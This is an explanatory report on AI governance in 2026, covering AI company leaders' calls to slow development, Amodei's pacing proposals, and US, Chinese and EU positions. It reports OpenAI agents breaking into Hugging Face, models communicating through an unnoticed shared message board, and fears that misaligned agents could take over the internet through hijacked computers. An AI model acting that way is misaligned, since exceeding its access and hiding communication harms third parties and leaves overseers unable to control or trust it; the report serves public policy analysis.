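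If the company handed over the model, a joint laboratory would have the staff and machines to study it. The UN's scientific panel would have less to work with, because it would have to rely on whatever the company or its government disclosed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups publish special reports on urgent topics, first as preliminary drafts. Such a report could warn every government, perhaps within weeks. The Global Dialogue would discuss the case at its next annual meeting.

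The same discovery might never reach any of these bodies if a military laboratory made it. CERN's convention excludes military work, and civil aviation rules don't cover military aircraft. IAEA inspectors stay out of the nuclear powers' weapons laboratories. The General Assembly left military AI off the agenda of its first debate for the Global Dialogue in September 2025.

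## What the heads of AI companies have said

By September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all supported slowing the development of AI. In May 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman had warned the US Senate against strict rules. An international agreement would restrict these companies first, and their heads know better than most officials what it would cost. They are also competing for customers, chips and investors, so their statements are worth comparing with what their companies do.

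### Sam Altman

In 2015, the year he helped found OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman AI was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026). In May 2023 he asked a Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency to license the most capable models, with the power to revoke licences. He also mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent for rules between countries. Six days later, he and two colleagues published their proposal for an international inspectorate.

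Altman testified to the Senate again in May 2025, at a hearing about how the United States could stay ahead of China. Senator Ted Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a heavy-handed system in which companies needed approval in advance, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". This was a real change from his earlier support for licences, which are a form of approval in advance, though Cruz's question was leading and Altman had only ever wanted licences for the most capable models.

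In 2026 he moved back towards regulation. Writing in the Financial Times, he proposed an international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. The United States would lead it, unlike in his 2023 proposal. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) explains that those that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. Certifying countries and rewarding them with trade is closer to the aviation model than to the IAEA, although Axios calls the proposal an "IAEA for AI".

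After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 29 July he told reporters at the Capitol that he had talked to White House officials about the need to "pace" AI as models grew more capable. He wanted the government, not any one company, to hold the tools to do this and decide when to use them. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September he named two major risks: humans losing control of AI, and one person or company gaining too much power.

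Altman's description of the danger has changed much less since 2015 than his view of what governments should do about it. His proposals have often matched the political mood in Washington. He asked for licences when senators were alarmed by ChatGPT, and argued against prior approval when a new administration wanted to deregulate. But in September 2026 he supported a slowdown that Trump had rejected. When Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", Altman replied that the president could win the Nobel Peace Prize instead, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

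### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories, and Willison (2026) lists Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and his co-founder Jack Clark.

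The number of signatories later passed 1,300. IFP finds three claims in the letter:

- Frontier companies are close to fully automating AI research.
- Automating it would create serious risks.
- Building the option to slow down is a good way to deal with those risks.

The third claim is about having the option to slow down, so someone who thought a slowdown premature could sign alongside someone who wanted one immediately. Leo Gao of OpenAI, who signed, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Others may have wanted only an emergency measure that nobody would use. But the signatories agreed that no company could slow down alone, because of "intense competitive pressure".

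Altman said OpenAI's researchers had helped to write the letter, so it was not a revolt against management. But it is also hard to explain the letter as a chief executive's publicity. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the leading AI companies employed about 5,000 technical staff. Even if the companies have grown since then and some signatories have other jobs, 1,200 people is a substantial part of the workforce. Many of them probably own shares that could lose value in a slowdown.

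For months, OpenAI had been training models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and its staff noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that this news alarmed many more people. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to keep growing at full speed "for much longer". Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes his hope that voluntary slowdowns would become common and his view that governments should make international coordination a top priority.

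### Dario Amodei

Amodei has changed his mind about how fast to develop AI while keeping the same view of China. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he suggested that a coalition of democracies should try to gain a clear advantage in AI by securing the supply chain, developing AI quickly and keeping advanced chips from its adversaries. The coalition would then win over more countries by using its military superiority to pressure them and offering them a share in the benefits of AI.

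He pursued both parts of this plan in 2025. After the AI summit in Paris that February, he said in a statement from Anthropic that the next one should make "the need for democracies to keep the lead" a central topic. In a submission to the US government, Anthropic urged officials to build on the export controls of Trump's first term and argued that the time for such controls was "now—not later".

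Amodei returned to the idea of a coalition in June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. Coalition members would share chips and chipmaking machines, and deny both to adversaries. They would agree on compatible safety standards, defend one another against hostile AI, and refuse to use AI for repression at home. Each government would keep full authority over its own affairs. Countries that were less natural allies could join once they met the standards, and ideally the whole world would join.

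At home, he wanted a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block the release of unsafe models. Until then he had mainly asked for transparency, because he thought legislators who wrote detailed rules too early would probably get them wrong. He now believed the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules. He did not yet ask companies to slow down, though Anthropic had called on 4 June for a globally coordinated mechanism that could pause AI development.

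He did so on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI is helping to build its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second is the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within six to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

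He also explains why he thought a pause made little sense when others proposed it in 2023. Nobody could have used the time well, he argues, because the models were too simple to study for the dangers that mattered, rather as one cannot learn human psychology from bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

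1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like that of employees. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements might break the law.
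3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible, and take the difficulty of verification seriously.

The second step poses a legal problem because competitors who agree to delay their products look like a cartel. Amodei wants an exemption from antitrust law, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

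Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state. The New Indian Express points out that an AI company would invite its own evaluators, have a contract with them and keep a narrow right to censor their findings. David Sacks, who advises Trump, says that METR, the research group Amodei names as an example, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. A foreign government asked to rely on the evaluators' word would probably want them to answer to someone other than the company, even though neither objection shows that they would be dishonest.

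### Part 2 and its speed limit

The second essay came out on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turns from the international plan to American legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) summarises what he wants the law to require:

- assessments of the risks before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
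- independent testing, with government power to block unsafe models
- embedded evaluators
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to develop its successors
- safety thresholds that companies must meet before they advance their models further

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, which stops a chain reaction from running out of control. Even if training a new model took no time, a 90-day wait would limit a company to about four generations of models a year, and a 60-day wait to about six. Anthropic has imposed a 14-day wait on its own models, with an exception for safety work. A wait of that length would allow about 26 generations a year.

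The plan limits the number of generations, but not how much each one improves on the last. This may be why Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety group, calls the proposed waiting periods "too fast". He says nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project doubt that anyone can reliably tell how dangerous a model will become. They fear companies would carry on much as before, but with official approval.

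Others think the plan gives officials too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never about controlling the officials who could shut it down. His criticism appears in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

### What Amodei thinks China would agree to

The September essay describes four levels of agreement with China, each harder than the last. The first is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and the fourth is a full pause.

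Amodei is hopeful only about the lowest level of agreement, a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) reports that he hoped Trump and Xi could agree to one at their September summit, and that he told CBS News of such weapons that "even the Chinese don't want that". He thinks a speed limit is worth pursuing over the longer term, but expects it to be "very difficult" because armies have reasons to want faster progress. *Silly* (A Plebe's Site, 2026) quotes this remark and objects that nobody could detect a breach of the biological weapons ban until it was too late. In November, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

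Amodei models the speed limit on SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can measure an AI's rate of self-improvement from outside. Amodei admits that companies might get around limits on computing power and other inputs.

Amodei's support for chip controls follows from his claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by half a month every month, so it lasts for 18 months. In that time the Americans make nine months' worth of normal progress, which gives safety researchers nine extra months. The extra time always equals the lead, however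 the companies spread out the slowdown.

Amodei wants an extra year or two, but according to Freedom Bunker he thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. He therefore needs a longer lead, or for China to slow down too. To lengthen the lead, he wants chip controls, better security at AI companies and a crackdown on distillation, in which one company trains its model on the answers of another's. If Chinese companies learn a lot from American models this way, slower American progress would slow them too, and the lead would last longer than those figures suggest.

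The same controls may make China less willing to slow down. Chen reports in *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* that a Chinese state newspaper called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a reader's letter in The Straits Times, argues that China can hardly be expected to negotiate with people who describe it as a "grave danger". The letter cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that a large American lead could provoke the kind of preventive attack discussed earlier. He also asks what kind of lead matters, since China could have the weaker model and still put AI into more factories and drones.

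Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should use the threat of throttling China's AI to obtain a deal that limits both countries. The United States could then trade away its chip controls. Amodei instead wants to coordinate with China while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing may accept that in an agreement on biological weapons, which neither country needs from AI. It is much less likely to do so in an agreement to limit the speed of AI development, because China would give up its chance to catch up and get no chips in return.

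### Other company heads

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind first favoured international institutions, but in July 2026 he proposed an American standards body. Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, praised the plan. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Hassabis also supported Amodei's September essay. Like the essay, his own plan allows for a slowdown. But Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

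Elon Musk signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and founded his own AI company, xAI, the same year. In September 2026 he replied "Dario is right" to Amodei's essay. A month earlier, according to The New Indian Express, he and the heads of Meta and Nvidia had each phoned Trump to stop a proposed self-regulatory body for the industry, objecting that it would entrench the three leading AI companies. Musk can consistently support a slowdown and oppose one particular regulator, but he has helped to block a plan without offering a detailed one of his own.

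Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia both defended open models in July 2026. They mainly fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI. Axios contrasts them with Amodei, who fears that dangerous abilities will spread faster than companies or governments can contain them.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, co-signed the 2023 proposal for an international scientific panel. In November 2025 he rejected the idea of a race to AGI and wrote that Microsoft would build a "humanist superintelligence", with limits on its autonomy and a focus on particular problems. This promise covers only Microsoft's products and does not bind other developers. Alexandr Wang took a harder line in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote and which relies on the threat of sabotage between states. He has since moved to Meta to lead its work on superintelligence.

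The founders of Chinese AI companies do not issue comparable warnings about human extinction, and none is publicly asking Beijing for a slowdown. According to Chan, they share their government's view that the danger is still a long way off. They are nevertheless working on AI that improves itself, and many are trying to move faster to catch up with American companies. The monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. But only five of the country's ten leading developers published safety test results with any release over the past year, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026). Founders may have private worries that they would rather not raise before their government does.

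### Whether the race is a choice

On 23 September 2026, Altman and Amodei warned the UN Security Council about AI. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, also spoke. Yoshua Bengio responded that the AI race is a choice.

In April, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questioned whether competition forces companies to move so fast. In *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026), she notes that Altman, Musk, Hassabis and Amodei seem unable to resist the race, yet all say that AI is extremely dangerous. She asks why they can't simply talk to one another and agree to stop. Similarly, the Korea Times points out that company heads often cite China as their reason for hurrying, even though the strongest pressure has come from one another.

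Each leader can reply that slowing down alone would achieve little and cost the company revenue that pays for its safety research. An agreement among the four would be more effective but might break antitrust law, and even a legal agreement would leave out Meta and the Chinese companies. Sacks argues that the two leading companies need no permission to slow down. He is right that the law lets either of them slow down alone, but it might treat a joint decision differently.

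Anthropic's conduct also weakens the claim that no company can slow down alone. Amodei says it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. Freedom Bunker reports that no particular incident led to the delay and that Anthropic will extend it if it isn't satisfied by January. But six weeks is far short of the year or two that Amodei wants, and Google did not follow. Bengio's answer therefore applies best to all the companies together, and to governments, which could exempt them from antitrust law or order them to slow down.

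### Whether to believe them

The simplest explanation for the warnings is that the company heads mean them. Altman expressed similar fears before OpenAI had a product, and Amodei says he was working on the risks of AI by 2016. Their employees share many of these fears. Still, both men have continued to build more capable models, and sincere people can convince themselves that the world is safer if they win, so what they are willing to give up is better evidence than how worried they sound.

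By that test, Anthropic has done more than its rivals. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Outsiders have only the company's word that training would otherwise have started in November, though the embedded evaluators might be able to confirm it. The 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait that Amodei wants the law to impose. Anthropic is therefore not yet following the rule it recommends, which is understandable if Amodei fears falling behind competitors who don't wait.

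A more suspicious reading is regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Testing and licensing cost a large company relatively little, because it already has lawyers and security teams, while a start-up might struggle to pay. Requiring certificates for each new ability could also preserve the ranking of companies at the time the system began. Anthropic would gain from that, since it was ahead of OpenAI in September 2026, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). The crackdown on distillation would hurt companies trying to catch up.

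Amodei's June proposal counts against this reading because it exempts models below a threshold of computing power, so it wouldn't apply to most start-ups. The Pentagon also blacklisted Anthropic in March, and the New Indian Express observes that companies don't usually capture a regulator that is punishing them. This is weak evidence, though, because Anthropic could be out of favour with the Pentagon and still influence a new AI agency.

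Anthropic has supported only one federal bill, an industry draft from October 2026, according to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. The draft would have overridden some state laws on AI and let the government block a dangerous model only if catastrophic harm was imminent. In November, Amodei wrote that states should be largely free to adopt stronger protections, almost the opposite of what his company had supported a month earlier. Anthropic also helped pass transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, but these mainly require companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents.

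Bullock considers Amodei's new essay very good but expects Anthropic to keep opposing strong laws. He suggests that someone write the federal bill Amodei describes and see whether Anthropic backs it. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that the company "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". Amodei has promised to make such legislation one of his top priorities, so he will have a chance to prove Bullock wrong in the new Congress. If he doesn't, the October bill will look less like a mistake and more like the company's real position. It would also suggest a different kind of capture, in which a company publicly asks for strict rules while privately helping to write weak ones.

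The timing of Amodei's essays makes it easy to suspect that they were publicity. Anthropic filed a draft for a sale of shares in early June, and it released Claude Fable 5 in the same week as Amodei's June essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. It was still preparing the sale in September, when press estimates put its value at more than $2 trillion. Amodei visited the Nasdaq stock exchange 11 days before the November essay. Investors could also take a claim that AI could soon take over the internet as a sign that the product is powerful. Karpf notes that the company had been telling investors its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

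But publicity alone explains what the companies said better than what they did. A company that only wanted to impress investors would hardly announce, around the time of its share sale, that it was holding back its newest models. It would have even less reason to ask for a government agency that could block them altogether. Publicity better explains Musk's and Altman's endorsements of the September essay. None of the endorsements named a rate at which AI should advance, so they committed the endorsers to nothing, as the New Indian Express points out. Altman did go further by promising that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators.

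The company heads may also be passing responsibility to governments. The employees asked Washington to build the brake, Altman wants elected officials to decide when to use it, and two of Amodei's three steps depend on governments. Nobody elected these men, which is a good argument for leaving such decisions to governments. Karpf argues this forcefully, asking why the AI industry should regulate itself at all. He thinks the public should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power. Handing over the decision becomes an excuse only if companies do nothing while they wait, or lobby against the powers they say governments need. Anthropic has taken some action, but its October bill is hard to defend by this standard.

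### What the statements changed

According to Axios, the founders and chief scientists of AI companies have taken up a campaign to slow AI development that once belonged to sceptics, academics and local opponents of data centres. Legislators who propose limiting the pace of development can now quote the people who build the models. This makes the idea harder to dismiss as ignorance of the technology, though Trump has dismissed it.

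The proposal for embedded evaluators has advanced furthest. Anthropic made it on 12 September, and OpenAI soon promised to admit evaluators too. Later that month, according to Amodei, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement with leading AI companies, recommended similar steps. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. Their experience could eventually help an international agreement, because inspections would require people who know how to follow a training run from inside a company. But so far the evaluators report on American companies under arrangements that no other country has agreed to.

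IFP's plan for verification tools starts from the three claims in the employees' letter. It proposes that the US and China use their talks to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities.

In Congress, the incidents seem to have mattered more than the essays. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced their Frontier Act in July, two months before Amodei called for a slowdown. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk". Two other members of the House cited the attack on Hugging Face when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act on 9 September, three days before Amodei published his essay.

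Chip controls gained support because of a scandal that had little to do with Amodei. In November, Huang acknowledged an affair with a woman whom US officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. He resigned from Nvidia, but the board reinstated him 11 days later after Trump lobbied it. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the scandal led members of both parties to push for stricter export controls in the year-end defence bill. Congress may therefore tighten the controls that Amodei wants before it considers his speed limit. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks stricter controls would strengthen Washington's position if it sought an AI treaty with China. That would be true only if Washington were willing to relax them in return, which Amodei has said it should not do.

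## How governments differ

When the UN Security Council first discussed AI, in July 2023, American, Chinese and British speakers all wanted countries to work on it together. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked the UN to coordinate guiding principles so that AI would not become a "runaway horse". The American delegate wanted cooperation to protect human rights, and warned governments against using AI to censor or repress people. Britain's foreign secretary, James Cleverly, said the world urgently needed to shape how such technologies are governed. Russia's delegate questioned whether the Council should be discussing AI at all, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*.

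By late 2026, the governments' positions had moved much further apart. The United States rejected global governance of AI, although its president had just announced "joint guardrails" with China. China wanted the UN to lead but refused to slow down. The European Union had a binding law but was reconsidering it. Many poorer countries cared more about getting the technology than about limiting it.

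### The United States

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" centralised control of AI by international bodies. He argued that broad overregulation encourages centralisation, stifles innovation and makes it more likely that someone will use AI "for tyranny and conquest". He also counted "so-called 'existential risks'" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress, according to the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*.

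Trump gave a different reason in his address to the General Assembly a year later. He said the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", and that he would not stifle something that would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. That month he was still calling fears about AI a "hoax", according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). The day after the address, Kratsios told the Security Council that governments should build their own expertise and institutions, and cooperate mainly by sharing best practices (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

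Kratsios mainly objects to creating an international body, which a pact between Trump and Xi wouldn't do. Trump objects to slowing down American companies, so his objection would apply if the pact had that effect.

Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its AI companies by treaty, because many of the world's largest are based there and it could regulate them under its own laws. This explains American policy well, but only for dangers that American law can prevent. Congress could ban a type of model in the United States, but it would need the Chinese government's help to stop a Chinese company from building the same one.

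Fear of China also makes it hard for Washington to say when it would accept limits. Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, heard from several people in Washington that a longer lead over China would make the country more comfortable with pacing. When she asked how long, nobody had a clear answer. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". American models have consistently scored higher than Chinese ones in evaluations over the past year, yet Americans keep describing China as catching up. Qian fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulation.

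Trump's tone changed in November. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" and "we have to watch it", according to VOA. Back in Washington on 20 November, he joked that super intelligence "may be too super" and said that he and Xi would set up joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would limit or when the two governments would negotiate them.

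He may also have had domestic reasons. Technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and in the midterm elections voters from both parties had opposed unlimited growth of data centres. But he does not seem to have meant that the industry should slow down, since at the same press conference he urged communities to accept data centres and said he would stop American companies from building them abroad.

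Donald Trump's cabinet disagrees about China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, has favoured selling it American chips. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, takes a harder line, although he has also done much of the work to set up the AI talks with China. According to The Straits Times, he said in a speech on 10 November that he wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep human judgment in command of AI, but that the two countries' approaches would not always converge. Bessent sees talking to China as compatible with restricting its technology, and said his aim in trade was to "de-risk, not to decouple".

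Some members of Congress want much more than guardrails. Yassamin Ansari wants a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and says neither can wait until 2027. Bernie Sanders has cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe out humanity, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Neither represents a majority. The new Congress that sits from January will have fewer Republicans, but members who oppose Trump on AI do not necessarily support a pause.

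### China

China still wants the UN to have the central role. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which China offered to host in Shanghai. At the Security Council in September 2026, its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency response mechanisms and cross-border cooperation, according to Hürriyet Daily News. In its stated positions, China is much more open to international regulation than the United States.

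The difference may be smaller in practice. Chatham House argues that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or its training methods. China can therefore support a UN body that writes principles and still refuse one that inspects laboratories. The verification tools described earlier might make inspection more acceptable, if engineers can make them secure enough.

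China also has practical reasons to prefer the UN. It has good relations with many developing countries, each of which has the same vote in the General Assembly as the United States. Beijing courts these countries with training and technology. *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳*, a July 2026 commentary on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, lists 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and a weather warning system for 30 countries. It adds that technical barriers and the politicisation of technology widen gaps and increase risk. If American chip controls are a danger, "global governance" should include removing them, which is a very different aim from limiting what companies build.

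Many Chinese scholars share the grievance about American controls. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, deputy director of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, argues in an article from the center that the last three US administrations all treated China as their most important competitor in AI. She traces the pressure from Trump's first-term restrictions on Huawei to reports that his second administration considered banning Chinese models altogether.

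The Party's other main interest is staying in control at home. *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (Puel, 2026), published in the French journal *Le Grand Continent*, describes China's AI race as inseparable from this aim. In late November, Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the Chinese intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology, and asked for faster legislation on AI. He warned that dangers such as deepfakes, "cognitive manipulation" and biased algorithms could weaken social trust and interfere with the state's decisions. Despite these concerns, he wanted the state to use more AI. He called for stronger central leadership by the Party and a national network that would use AI to detect threats in real time, according to Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026).

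#### Why China won't slow down

On 17 July 2026 Xi said that AI, like a fine horse, should run "both fast and steady". Zhang used a similar image in 2023, but talked only about keeping hold of the horse. According to the commentary on *Qiushi*'s website, Xi's phrase means that AI development stagnates without speed and becomes reckless without stability.

A week later, the same website discussed the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The article, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟, 2026), asks in its title who should take the blame if AI gets out of control. It treats loss of control as a real risk and quotes Hinton's warnings, but also gives the view of sceptics such as Yann LeCun. It calls for faster governance while development continues, and firmly rejects any refusal to develop AI. It criticises the EU for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation, and the United States for leaving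 AI to the market with too little attention to safety. The article presents the attack as proof that the American approach is unsafe, which gives Beijing an argument for its own system. It does not suggest that Chinese companies should pause.

The *Global Times*, a nationalist Party newspaper, was blunter on 30 November. Its article *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* mocked an American opinion article that predicted China would panic about AI and clamp down on its companies. It called the American discussion a "politically charged debate over whether to arbitrarily slow AI development" and described China's progress as fast, steady and well guided. Newspapers like this one write partly to irritate foreigners, so the tone is weak evidence of what officials think in private, but the newspaper's position on speed is the same as Xi's.

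#### The *Qiushi* warning

On 16 November *Qiushi* itself published a much stronger warning, describing an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, an American specialist in Chinese AI policy, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

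The Party controls what appears in *Qiushi*, so its readers can take the danger of runaway AI as a fit subject for serious discussion. An official who wanted to raise it in a meeting would now have something safe to quote. Its appearance in *Qiushi* is also some evidence against Kyle Chan's view, described earlier, that Chinese leaders don't see AI as an existential threat.

But the LessWrong post gives good reasons for caution. Some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy, and the article doesn't call for a slowdown. The translation is also uncertain, because 智能爆发 can mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which sounds less like the runaway self-improvement that worries American researchers. Three days after the article appeared, Xi spoke to Trump only of safety risks and human control, as he had in September. A real shift would show up elsewhere,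 such as in rules on AI that improves itself or a proposal at the UN to limit it.

Some Chinese scientists go further than the Party. Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing and briefed the UN Security Council in 2023, told a forum there in July 2026 that there had always been a risk of AI replacing people and causing human extinction. 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) also quotes him as saying that people must never forget their responsibility to control AI. He expects that superintelligence would be hard to understand and therefore hard to control, and in an interview on the subject that February he argued for putting safety first. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) ran extracts from the interview under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

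A commentator from *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, interviewed Zeng, which gave Zeng's views official publicity. *China Daily* added that those views didn't necessarily represent its own. The Party evidently tolerates this argument, but no leader has adopted it. One reason may be that the people building the technology don't press it. The LessWrong post's author has the impression that Chinese companies have begun to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, so the danger that worries Zeng would seem remote to them.

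### The European Union

The EU has gone furthest in turning its position into law. Its AI Act, which took effect in stages from 2024, sorts AI by use. It bans a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and requires checks on "high-risk" products such as software that ranks job applicants. It also has rules for general-purpose models like those behind chatbots.

The strictest of these apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to:

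1. notify the European Commission
2. test the model and reduce any serious risks
3. report serious incidents
4. protect the model from theft

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach. But the Act doesn't limit how large or capable a model can be. Developers take on more duties once a model's training compute passes a threshold, which is ten times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban training. The Act also excludes military and national security uses, so it wouldn't cover the projects that rival governments fear most.

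Europe has also produced a treaty that countries elsewhere can join. The Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It was the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Governments that ratify it must ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must apply it to public authorities, but they can choose how to deal with private companies and can exempt national security. The United States signed under Joe Biden, but Trump's administration has shown no interest in ratifying it.

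The convention shows that states can agree on binding rules for AI, but that those rules are modest when states want to keep their freedom of action. A government could comply fully while companies on its territory trained superintelligence, as long as it protected people's rights.

The EU has wanted other countries to copy its approach, as they did with its privacy law. Chatham House finds that this "Brussels Effect" has yet to appear in AI. Critics complain that Europe regulates an industry in which it has few leading companies, and some countries that might have followed it have turned to Washington or Beijing instead. Fear of slow growth and of American retaliation has pushed the EU towards a softer approach. Its code of practice for general-purpose models, which most major developers have agreed to follow, explains how to meet the AI Act's requirements but isn't itself binding.

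Money is another problem. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce the AI Act, while one industry estimate put investment by the largest data centre companies at $527 billion in 2026 alone. Regulators don't need to match this spending, but they do need staff who understand the models.

EU members also disagree with each other. France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the Act's rules on general-purpose models before it passed, because they worried about competitiveness. France has its own developer, Mistral, to protect. But at the Security Council in September 2026, the French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, called for an international framework to regulate AI. These positions can be consistent, because a rule that also binds Mistral's American and Chinese competitors would not put it at the disadvantage that a rule binding only Europeans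 would.

### Britain

Britain held the first global AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, recognised that the most advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain also set up the first government institute for testing frontier models, but it has not passed a general AI law.

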